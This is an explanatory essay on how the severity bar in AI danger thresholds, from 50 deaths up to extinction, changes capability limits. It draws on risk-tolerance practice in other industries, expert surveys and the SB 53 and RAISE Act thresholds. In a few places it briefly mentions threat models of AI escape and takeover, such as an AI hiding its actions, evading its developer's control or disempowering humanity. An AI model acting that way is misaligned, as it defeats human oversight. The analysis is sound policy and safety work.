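# How severe a catastrophe must be for an AI system to count as dangerous

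## What does a severity level do in a danger threshold?

A danger threshold is a rule for deciding when an artificial intelligence (AI) system has become too capable to use without extra protection. AI companies write these rules into their safety policies, and lawmakers have begun to write them into statutes. Most of the rules concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models. They cover harms such as biological attacks, sabotage of power grids and AI systems escaping human control. Every rule depends on a choice of *severity bar*, the least harm that counts as a catastrophe. The same model can count as dangerous if the bar is 50 deaths but not if it is human extinction.

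*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers an AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that, without safeguards, the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%. Its central estimate of the deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. If the severity level is set at 50 deaths, this system is dangerous on almost any view of acceptable odds, even if it has no other alarming skill. The low end of the range is two thousand times that level, and the 1% excludes smaller attacks, such as an anthrax release, that could kill 50 people without starting an epidemic.

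If the threshold is extinction, the virology coach counts as safe, in the narrow sense that the threshold gives no reason to add safeguards. Ten million deaths would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone. A pathogen with 99.99% lethality would still leave more than 800,000 survivors, and the team thought the main obstacle would be communities that had isolated themselves. To cause extinction, an AI system would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, win human help, hide its actions, and be able to continue after losing human support. The virology coach meets none of these conditions. In a case of misuse, a human group could supply the objective, but it would also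 have difficulty reaching the isolated communities.

### Risk and three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. A severity level sets only how severe the harm must be, so someone must also decide what chance of reaching that level is too high. This chance is called the *tolerance*.

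The same paper separates three kinds of threshold. A *compute threshold* is an amount of calculation used in training. The European Union's AI Act, for example, singles out general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers can forecast this number early, which makes it a convenient first filter, but it is a poor guide to harm. A *capability threshold* is a specified ability, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon, that triggers stronger safeguards. Evaluators can test for the ability, but the risk also depends on how many people would want to misuse the model and how well society could defend itself, which the test doesn't measure. A *risk threshold* directly limits the likelihood of a harm of a given severity. For example, a company might decide that its system must not increase by more than Y percentage points the chance that cybercriminals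 do X amount of economic damage.

Only a risk threshold includes an explicit severity level. A capability threshold depends on one too, because whoever set it had to judge which harm the capability leads to and whether that harm was bad enough to matter. Readers may be unable to tell from the threshold what that judgement was.

### From severity bar to capability limit

The *capability limit* is the level of capability above which a system counts as dangerous under a given bar unless someone adds safeguards. Nobody can observe this limit directly, and developers write capability thresholds to try to mark where it lies. Koessler and colleagues describe a way to estimate it that has a precedent in American nuclear regulation. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues later developed a similar procedure in more detail in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

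The first step is to set the severity level, which needs a unit (deaths, injuries, dollars, or an event such as a terrorist group acquiring a weapon) and a scope (which causes count, over what period, and where). Numbers with different scopes can't be compared directly. For example, American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all the hazards together. The total allowed risk hardly changed, but someone who compared only the two numbers would think the rule had become about three times as lax.

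A danger threshold also needs a tolerance, which is the highest acceptable likelihood of harm at the chosen severity. American aviation regulators accept at most one failure that prevents safe flight and landing per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. There is no agreed figure for larger disasters. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident with 1,000 deaths runs from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. Two regulators with the same severity bar can therefore accept likelihoods that differ by a factor of 100,000. As an illustration for AI, Campos and colleagues give a tolerance of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to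 damage critical infrastructure. That looks loose next to the other figures, but such damage could kill far fewer than 1,000 people.

The third step is a *threat model*, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to the harm. Righetti's has six quantities:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make the virus
- what share the authorities or other defences would stop
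- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would take off into an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

With the coaching model in circulation, the number of people able to carry out the attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, partly because Righetti assumes the graduates who gain this ability are less likely to try than people with doctorates in laboratory biology.

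The danger threshold is the capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. Suppose a regulator sets the severity level at 50 deaths and will accept an increase of half a percentage point in the yearly probability of such a catastrophe. (Where a danger existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to count the absolute increase that AI causes.) On Righetti's estimates, the coaching skill adds about 0.9 points, so it is over the threshold. Now suppose the severity level is 10 million deaths and nothing else changes. If Righetti's range describes the spread of outcomes, roughly one such epidemic in twenty would be that bad. The yearly chance would then be about 0.05%, and the same skill would be well under the threshold on this pathway. In general, how far the threshold moves depends on how quickly the probability falls as harms get larger.

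Campos and colleagues describe a relation between the tolerance, the measured capability and the measured strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. A developer who cannot reach the required safeguard strength has to pause development. Campos and colleagues add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice capability is the main thing a developer can vary.

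Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them. A company might find that its risk estimate exceeds the tolerance and still leave the capability threshold where it was, because the capability brings large benefits or because the estimate is unreliable. Their main concern was unreliable estimates, since there are few past incidents to learn from and a company that wants to release a model has a motive to arrive at a low number. Righetti's figures illustrate how uncertain these estimates can be. The six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records who reviewed his work gave median estimates of a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which puts the coaching skill exactly at the regulator's threshold of half a percentage point. Righetti's own 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%.

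They also remarked that companies seemed to look more at whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm than at how likely it was to do so. They worried that this makes capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may strengthen its defences. Leaving out likelihood also means that severity alone decides whether a model counts as dangerous. Almost any capable model contributes to 50 deaths in some imaginable scenario, so a low bar with no tolerance attached would count nearly every model as dangerous, while disputes over an extinction bar would depend on what scenarios people can imagine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, which captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the surrounding conditions.

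In May 2024 sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to name thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how they had chosen them, and to give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds could be based on capabilities, risk estimates or other factors, and the text gives no figure for how bad a risk must be to count as severe. At the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

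The company policies that followed did little to fill the gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and every one got less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise observed in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these policies typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in aviation or nuclear power.

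### Four notions of danger

People who call an AI risk severe may mean any of four outcomes. One is *mass-casualty harm*, an event that kills or gravely injures dozens to many thousands of people but leaves society functioning. A threshold of 50 deaths is near the bottom of this range.

*Civilisational damage* is harm that breaks the institutions or infrastructure on which much of the world depends, whether or not anyone can rebuild them. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article, some people would survive a war fought with all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads and might rebuild, so such a war would belong in this category.

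*Loss of control* means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it is irreversible when they have no way to regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its classification on whether control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, and notes that even the impossible cases will not always lead to extinction.

*Extinction* is the death of every human being. It is the clearest example of an existential catastrophe, a broader term that also includes any other permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

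These four severity levels don't quite form a single scale, because they differ in size, permanence and the kind of capability they require. Loss of control could be permanent without killing anybody. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is larger than the usual idea of a mass-casualty event but need not break the world's institutions. Getting better at teaching virology doesn't make a model able to resist shutdown. Evaluators can measure the teaching skill by giving graduates a laboratory task and seeing how many more succeed with the model's help. To measure the ability to escape control, they have to look at how a system acts on its own and whether it can hide what it is doing. Changing the severity level can therefore change which capability evaluators measure, as well as how much of it they consider too much.

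### The useful-but-safe range

A capability limit matters in practice because it sets the top of the *useful-but-safe range*, which starts where a system becomes useful for some purpose. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes one such range, a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can greatly improve humanity's ability to make AI safe but cannot disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Where the range starts depends on the purpose, since helping people coordinate may take less capability than doing research on AI safety. The limit at the top depends on how severe a catastrophe must be to count. Carlsmith's bar, disempowerment, is high, so a system in the middle of his range could easily be beyond a limit set at 50 deaths.

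Carlsmith is not sure that his range exists. Systems might become able to disempower humanity before they become useful enough, or progress might be so fast that developers pass through the range with no time to benefit. A commenter named John objected that safety depends on much besides capability, and that what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right may be very different from what it can safely deploy given how companies actually behave. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified on purpose. He had already listed "differing severities of rogue behavior" among the complications he left out, and he uses a single threshold for loss of control instead.

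Better countermeasures raise the top of the range, so passing a limit usually means that developers must add safeguards, and seldom that use must stop. The Seoul signatories promised to withhold a model altogether only "in the extreme", where no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. Bengio and colleagues tabulated what companies' policies require at each tier, and most of the requirements are security controls, monitoring or restricted access. A few policies require a halt. OpenAI's requires it to suspend further development at the upper tier until safeguards reach a stated standard, and Meta's requires it to stop development at the top tier. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help towards biological weapons, and they released the models with added safeguards.

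## How far does the limit move when the severity bar is raised?

When the regulator in the earlier example raised the severity bar from 50 deaths to 10 million and kept the same tolerance, the virology coach went from dangerous to acceptable. But few people would accept the same odds of 10 million deaths as of 50. If the regulator had also made the tolerance a little more than ten times stricter, the coach would still have counted as dangerous, even with a bar 200,000 times higher. The effect of a higher bar depends on how quickly the probability of harm and the tolerance each fall as harms get larger.

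### A simple model

The model below is only an illustration. No regulator uses it, and its numbers are there to keep the arithmetic easy. Suppose the yearly chance that a system of capability *c* causes *s* deaths or more is

r(c) · (s/s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>

Here s<sub>0</sub> is a reference size, set at 50 deaths throughout, and r(c) is the chance of at least that many deaths, which rises with capability. Statisticians call the chance that harm reaches a given size or more an *exceedance probability*. The exponent α (alpha) describes how fast this probability falls as the size increases. If α is 1, harm at least ten times as large is ten times less likely, and if α is 2, it is a hundred times less likely.

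Suppose also that the tolerance for *s* deaths or more is

t<sub>0</sub> · (s/s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

where t<sub>0</sub> is the tolerance at 50 deaths and β (beta) describes how fast the tolerance tightens. If β is 0, the regulator accepts the same odds for a harm of any size. The system reaches its capability limit when the chance of harm equals the tolerance, which happens when

r(c) = t<sub>0</sub> · (s/s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>α−β</sup>

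The right-hand side is the highest chance of 50 deaths that the rule lets through once its bar is at *s*.

Now measure capability in steps, each of which doubles r. Say the tolerance at 50 deaths is one in 1,000 per year, and a system sits exactly at the limit. The regulator then raises the bar 100-fold, to 5,000 deaths. With α at 1, the system's chance of causing that many deaths is one in 100,000, and what happens next depends on β:

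- **β = 0.** The tolerance is still one in 1,000, so r can grow 100-fold before the system reaches it. A hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so the limit moves up 6.6 steps.
- **β = 1.** The tolerance drops to one in 100,000, which is exactly the system's chance of causing 5,000 deaths. The limit stays where it was.
- **β = 2.** The tolerance drops to one in 10 million. The system is now 100 times over it, and the limit moves down 6.6 steps.

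So a higher bar widens the useful-but-safe range only if the tolerance tightens more slowly than the probability of harm falls with severity. The wider range also permits a greater risk of smaller harms. In the β = 0 case, the rule now allows a system with a one-in-ten chance every year of killing at least 50 people. If the regulator had started with a tolerance above 1%, the higher bar would have removed the limit altogether, because even a system certain to kill 50 people would have only a 1% chance of killing 5,000.

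Righetti's coaching skill raised the yearly chance of an epidemic about sevenfold, or 2.7 doublings, so a shift of 6.6 steps equals roughly two and a half such increases. A safeguard that stopped 99 out of 100 attacks would move the limit just as far without changing the bar. The number of steps also depends on how steeply risk grows with capability. If each step multiplied r by ten instead of two, the same change in the bar would move the limit only two steps.

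### How fast do large harms thin out?

Researchers have estimated α for several kinds of disaster from historical records. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) found a pattern in attacks worldwide since 1968 that corresponds to an α of about 1.4, so attacks with ten times as many deaths were roughly 25 times rarer. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) implies an α of about 0.5 for wars between states since 1823, so a war ten times as deadly is only about three times rarer. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) found an α below 1 for epidemics.

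These differences matter a good deal for the limit. Applied to the same 100-fold rise in the bar, they give the following shifts, in doublings of risk:

| How harms thin out | Same tolerance at every size (β = 0) | Tolerance falls in proportion (β = 1) | Tolerance falls with the square (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like wars (α = 0.5) | up 3.3 | down 3.3 | down 10 |
| In proportion to size (α = 1) | up 6.6 | no change | down 6.6 |
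| Like terrorist attacks (α = 1.4) | up 9.3 | up 2.7 | down 4 |

An α of 1 or less also makes average harm difficult to use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) suggests that regulators could use risk models to estimate the expected harm from AI and set thresholds based on it. When α is 1 or less, the expected harm is mathematically infinite. In reality, the size of the world's population or economy keeps it finite, but it then depends almost entirely on the largest and rarest events, which modellers know least about.

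It's unclear which row AI belongs in. A terrorist with a chatbot might cause harms similar to past terrorism, or the chatbot might mainly help with the few methods that can kill millions. Righetti's epidemic doesn't fit any row. If the range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths covers nine outcomes in ten, then nearly every such epidemic kills more than 5,000 people, and α is close to zero from 50 deaths to 100,000 but around 1.7 above the central estimate of 2.5 million. For this pathway, raising the bar from 50 deaths to 5,000 leaves the limit almost unchanged if the regulator keeps the same tolerance, but lowers it by the full 6.6 steps if the regulator tightens the tolerance in proportion.

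### How fast do regulators tighten the tolerance?

Regulators of chemical plants, dams and other industrial hazards have been choosing values of β for decades, though not under that name. Koessler and colleagues note that when these regulators set limits on deaths, they usually choose several pairs of severity and likelihood instead of one. They can draw these pairs as a line on an *F–N diagram*, which has the number of deaths (N) on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents with at least that many deaths (F) on the vertical axis. Both scales are logarithmic, so a power law appears as a straight line whose steepness is its exponent. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, part of an online engineering textbook, describes such a line by its starting point, slope and cut-off. Engineers plot a curve for their own installation on the same diagram, and the curve should stay below the line.

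*Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), classes an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. HSE later estimated that about 50 of the country's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were over this limit. Analysts usually draw a line with a slope of −1 through the point HSE set, which makes β equal to 1. *Flood risk evaluation* gives the Dutch criterion for industrial installations, which starts at one in 1,000 per year for a single death and has a slope of −2.

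At 50 deaths, the British line allows one accident in 5,000 years and the Dutch line one in 2.5 million, a 500-fold difference. At 5,000 deaths, the British line allows one in 500,000 years and the Dutch line one in 25 billion, a 50,000-fold difference. If AI harms became rarer with severity at an α of 1, a British-style regulator could raise the bar from 50 deaths to 5,000 without moving the capability limit, but a Dutch-style regulator would have to lower the limit by 6.6 steps.

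*Flood risk evaluation* calls a slope of 1 "risk neutral", since it gives equal weight to probability and to the number of deaths, and a slope of 2 "risk averse". The usual reason for the steeper slope is that the public minds one accident with 100 deaths more than 100 accidents with one death each. A steep line also favours designs with less potential for very large accidents, according to *Societal risk criteria*, a guide by the safety consultancy Risktec. The objection is that the people who die in small accidents matter just as much, and a regulator with a slope of 2 may spend money on preventing one large disaster when the money would have saved more lives elsewhere. But a large enough disaster also does damage that a count of deaths leaves out, for example when it overwhelms hospitals or brings down a government. This is a reason for a slope above 1 that doesn't depend on public dread.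 People who put a very high value on avoiding extinction can also express that with a slope above 1.

In practice, the lines are less strict than they look. British regulators divide risks into an intolerable region, a broadly acceptable region and a middle region where operators must reduce risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, tells inspectors to take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go" when they judge what is grossly disproportionate. But HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions where the only concern is this kind of societal risk, and asks operators to take cheap measures voluntarily. The published β may therefore be higher than the β a company faces in practice.

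Aviation regulators use categories of failure instead of a line. For large aircraft, the guideline limit is about one in 100,000 flight-hours for a "major" failure, which might injure people on board, and one in 10 million for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a few of them. For a "catastrophic" failure, which usually destroys the aircraft, it is the one in a billion already mentioned. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before. If each category is about ten times as bad as the one before, β is 2, and if each is 100 times as bad, β is 1. Regulators define the categories in words, so β has no single right value. The British nuclear limits don't determine β, because they concern one person's risk of death and don't distinguish an accident that kills one person from an accident that kills thousands.

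All of these rules either tighten as harms get worse or don't address severity. None of them applies the same odds to 50 deaths as to 5,000. A company or government that raised the bar for AI and kept the tolerance fixed would be unusual, and a regulator who followed other industries would not be expected to use the β = 0 column of the table.

### When several bars apply at once

A rule can have more than one severity bar, each with its own allowed probability. It might allow a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of 50 deaths and a one-in-10-million yearly chance of 5,000. Each bar gives a capability limit, and a system has to meet all of them, so the lowest limit governs. With α at 1, the 5,000-death bar gives a limit 6.6 steps below the other, so the 50-death bar has no effect. If the rule instead allowed a one-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths, the 5,000-death bar would have no effect, because any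 system that met the 50-death bar would easily meet it too.

On an F–N diagram, growing capability pushes the system's curve upwards, and the limit is the point where the curve first touches the line. If the curve falls more steeply than the line, they touch at the left-hand end, among the small harms. If the line is steeper, they touch at the right-hand end, among the largest harms that the rule covers. A regulator who writes a long list of severity levels may therefore find that only the level at one end ever decides anything. (This holds for straight lines. Real curves bend, as Righetti's does, and can touch in the middle.)

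If the line is the steeper of the two, where it stops also matters a great deal. With α at 1, β at 2 and a tolerance of one in 1,000 for 50 deaths, extending the line to eight billion deaths lowers the limit by 27 steps and sets the tolerance for the death of everyone at one in 26 billion billion per year. No safety engineer could show that any system met that standard. A regulator who wants to use the Dutch slope would need a cut-off or a separate rule for the worst outcomes.

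Adding a higher severity bar to a rule while keeping the lower one can never loosen the rule, but replacing the lower bar with the higher one can. People who argue for an extinction bar sometimes mean adding it and sometimes mean replacing a lower bar with it, and the two proposals can have opposite effects on which systems a company may release.

Working out several limits on a common scale is also useful, even if only one ends up governing. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies which set capability thresholds without reference to risk may accidentally accept much more risk from one capability, such as autonomy, than from another, such as persuasion. Stating each harm in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, would show whether that had happened.

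### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to put probabilities on different severities of AI harm. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read each other's estimates and reasons, and then revise their own. The study recruited 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks over the five years to 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

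For each risk, experts spread 100 points across five levels of severity:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
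| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The full scale has eight more columns, for harms such as damage to infrastructure, privacy and democratic norms. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm at the highest level that applied. An event with no deaths could therefore count as catastrophic if it cost $100 billion or locked in an authoritarian government.

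Experts gave two sets of answers. One assumed "business as usual", with no new measures aimed at AI, and the other assumed that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These were the averages for four of the highest-rated risks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
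|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

Competition between developers has almost the same mean severity as dangerous capabilities, but its chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower, so experts must have assigned more of its probability to the middle levels. A rule based on average severity would treat the two risks alike, but a rule with a bar at a million deaths might not.

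Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and gave every risk at least a 5% chance even with pragmatic efforts. For the four risks in the table, those efforts cut the chance of catastrophe by two-fifths to three-fifths. In the model, this reduction equals about one step of capability, far less than the 6.6 steps for a 100-fold change in the severity bar.

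Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that risks of this size would be considered intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The gap is large. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, whereas the British line, if extended to a million deaths, would allow one in 100 million a year. But that line applies to a single industrial site, while the experts were judging the whole world's use of AI, and many of the catastrophes they had in mind may have been financial or political. MIT Sloan also warns against adding the 24 probabilities, because the categories overlap.

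The estimates may be too high. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practised forecasters do. They also concede that the columns of the scale don't match, since authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

The researchers first planned to count a loss of $10 billion as catastrophic, but experts in the study's pilot tests objected that some AI-related risks already did more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the bar to $100 billion, which left losses between the two figures without a severity level. A bar that ordinary events already exceed can't distinguish catastrophes from those events, and a regulator who sets one in dollars may run into the same problem.

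The study does not directly supply a value for α because its severity levels are too broad. Its "severe" level runs from about 100 deaths to a million, so it includes both a bar at 5,000 and a bar at 500,000, and the top level covers everything from a million deaths to extinction. Saeri and colleagues mention earlier forecasting tournaments that set the bar at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Going from 21.5% at one million deaths to those figures at 800 million would imply an α between about 0.6 and 1.1. That range is plausible, but it comes from comparing different people's answers to different questions, and Saeri and colleagues call comparison with the tournaments difficult. If the range were right, raising the bar from one million deaths to 800 million at a fixed tolerance would move the limit up by between 6 and 11 doublings of risk.

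### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that a system gets to larger harms by having more of the same capability. This is reasonable for moving from 50 deaths to 5,000 in a cyberattack on hospitals, where a better attacker reaches more hospitals. It is a poor description of extinction or a takeover by AI. Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a system would not threaten humanity as a whole however good it became at helping people release it. The conditions that Vermeer's team listed for extinction have little to do with teaching laboratory skills. As the bar rises, some threat models drop out and others replace them, each with its own r, α and relevant capability. The limits for extinction and for 50 deaths may therefore apply to different capabilities, in which case neither can be called higher than the other.

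Even within one threat model, capability may change the shape of the curve as well as its height. The model assumes that greater capability multiplies the chance of every size of harm by the same amount, but a system that plans and runs whole attacks might raise the chance of a huge disaster by a larger factor than the chance of a small one. If α fell from 1 to 0.7 as systems improved, raising the bar 100-fold at constant tolerance would raise the limit by 4.7 steps instead of 6.6. A regulator who had measured α on earlier systems would then set the limit too high.

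Each step doubles the risk by definition, but nobody has a scale of capability with that property. Even the single category of "dangerous capabilities" in the Delphi study includes deception, weapons development, persuasion, political strategy, hacking, AI research, an AI's awareness of its own situation and its ability to spread copies of itself. A developer can measure some of these with tests, but a score that rises from 40% to 60% might correspond to half a doubling of risk or to five. A single new AI system could also cross several steps at once, so a company might get very little warning even when two bars are 6.6 steps apart.

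The probability estimates are likely the weakest part. There is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate r or α from, and Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the tails, which are all that matter when the bar is high. Errors in α also matter more the further the bar moves. An error of 0.1 shifts the limit by about two-thirds of a step when the bar goes from 50 deaths to 5,000, and by 2.7 steps when it goes from 50 deaths to the death of everyone. So the arithmetic is most useful for comparing bars that are fairly close together and concern the same kind of harm.

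## How severe must a catastrophe be in law?

California's and New York's laws on frontier AI both set the severity threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union regulates the same models without a casualty figure. Britain and China have official disaster scales, on which 50 deaths would rank at very different levels.

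### How the number came down to 50

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of certain harms. One was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The others were mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill did not define "mass casualties" or give a number of deaths.

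Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, reprinted in part in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 staff analysis, *SB 53*, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. In the reprinted passages, he does not dispute the bill's severity threshold.

The successor bill, SB 53, did set a numerical threshold, which in the draft of 8 July 2025 was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The July analysis called this a high threshold under which "only the most dire situations are captured". The casualty threshold was down to 50 by 2 September, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, and was still 50 when the bill became law on 29 September.

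The staff analyses report the new casualty threshold without explaining it. The Assembly committee's September analysis, also called *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 ways legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, such as dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The list doesn't include halving the threshold, which widens the bill. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill was weakened in late August and again by 5 September, so the threshold fell while most other provisions were getting weaker. The lower threshold may have been a concession to the bill's supporters, but that is a guess.

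New York followed a similar route. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses "more than fifty people" and gives no reason for the number. The closest thing to a reason is in a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, which notes that the two states now share one definition of catastrophic risk. New York probably took the number from California.

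| Text | Killed or seriously injured | Damage | Must the harm come from one incident? | Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Yes |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | Over $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No |
| SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Yes | No |
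| RAISE Act as passed | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Yes | No |

Halving the threshold has little effect on the capability limit. In the model from the previous section, with the tolerance held constant, it lowers the limit by half a step if the frequency of AI harms falls with size as it does for wars, and by 1.4 steps if it falls as it does for terrorist attacks. It makes no difference for Righetti's epidemic, since nearly all such epidemics would kill far more than 100 people. The provisions in the last column of the table matter more. When New York lowered its threshold, it also dropped its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A company could find the amended law less burdensome despite the lower threshold.

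### What SB 53 counts as a catastrophe

The statute, which a database of AI laws reprints as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above the bar. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
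- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Serious injuries count the same as deaths, so an event could meet the statute's threshold without killing anyone. Summaries often omit injuries. For example, the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", which is considerably higher than the statute's.

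The casualty and financial thresholds are roughly consistent if everyone affected dies. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at a little over $13 million, so $1 billion is equivalent to about 75 deaths. But the financial threshold is probably easier to reach. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage without using a frontier model.

"Materially contribute" means that the model need not be the main cause, but the statute doesn't specify how large its contribution must be. New York's original bill set a stricter test when a human carried out the attack. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be a foreseeable result of those activities, and it had to be possible for better design or security to prevent or reduce the harm.

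There is no tolerance in the definition. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a yearly risk of one in 100 or one in 100,000. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds. Two companies could therefore apply the same 50-person bar, set their capability limits many steps apart, and both comply. (The next section looks at what they chose.)

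Three exclusions narrow the definition further. It leaves out risks from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI foundation model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software without contributing materially. A separate clause says that a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, is not property damage. A plain reading of the text gives these results:

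| Case | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives a group expert help with a nerve agent, and the attack seriously injures 60 people but kills nobody | Yes | Injuries count, and help with chemical weapons is on the list |
| The model gives the group only instructions that are also in a published manual | No | The information is publicly available |
| A hacker directs a model step by step in an attack on hospitals, and 200 patients die | No | A human was overseeing the attack |
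| A model carries out the same attack with no meaningful human oversight | Yes | An unsupervised cyberattack is on the list |
| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion in one operation | Yes | Theft is on the list, and property can be intangible |
| An unsupervised cyberattack does $100 million of damage and wipes $50 billion off the victim's share price | No | The fall in the share price doesn't count |
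| A model running a chemical plant makes an error that kills 80 workers | No | An accident is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime |
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over a year | No | There is no single incident and nothing on the list fits |

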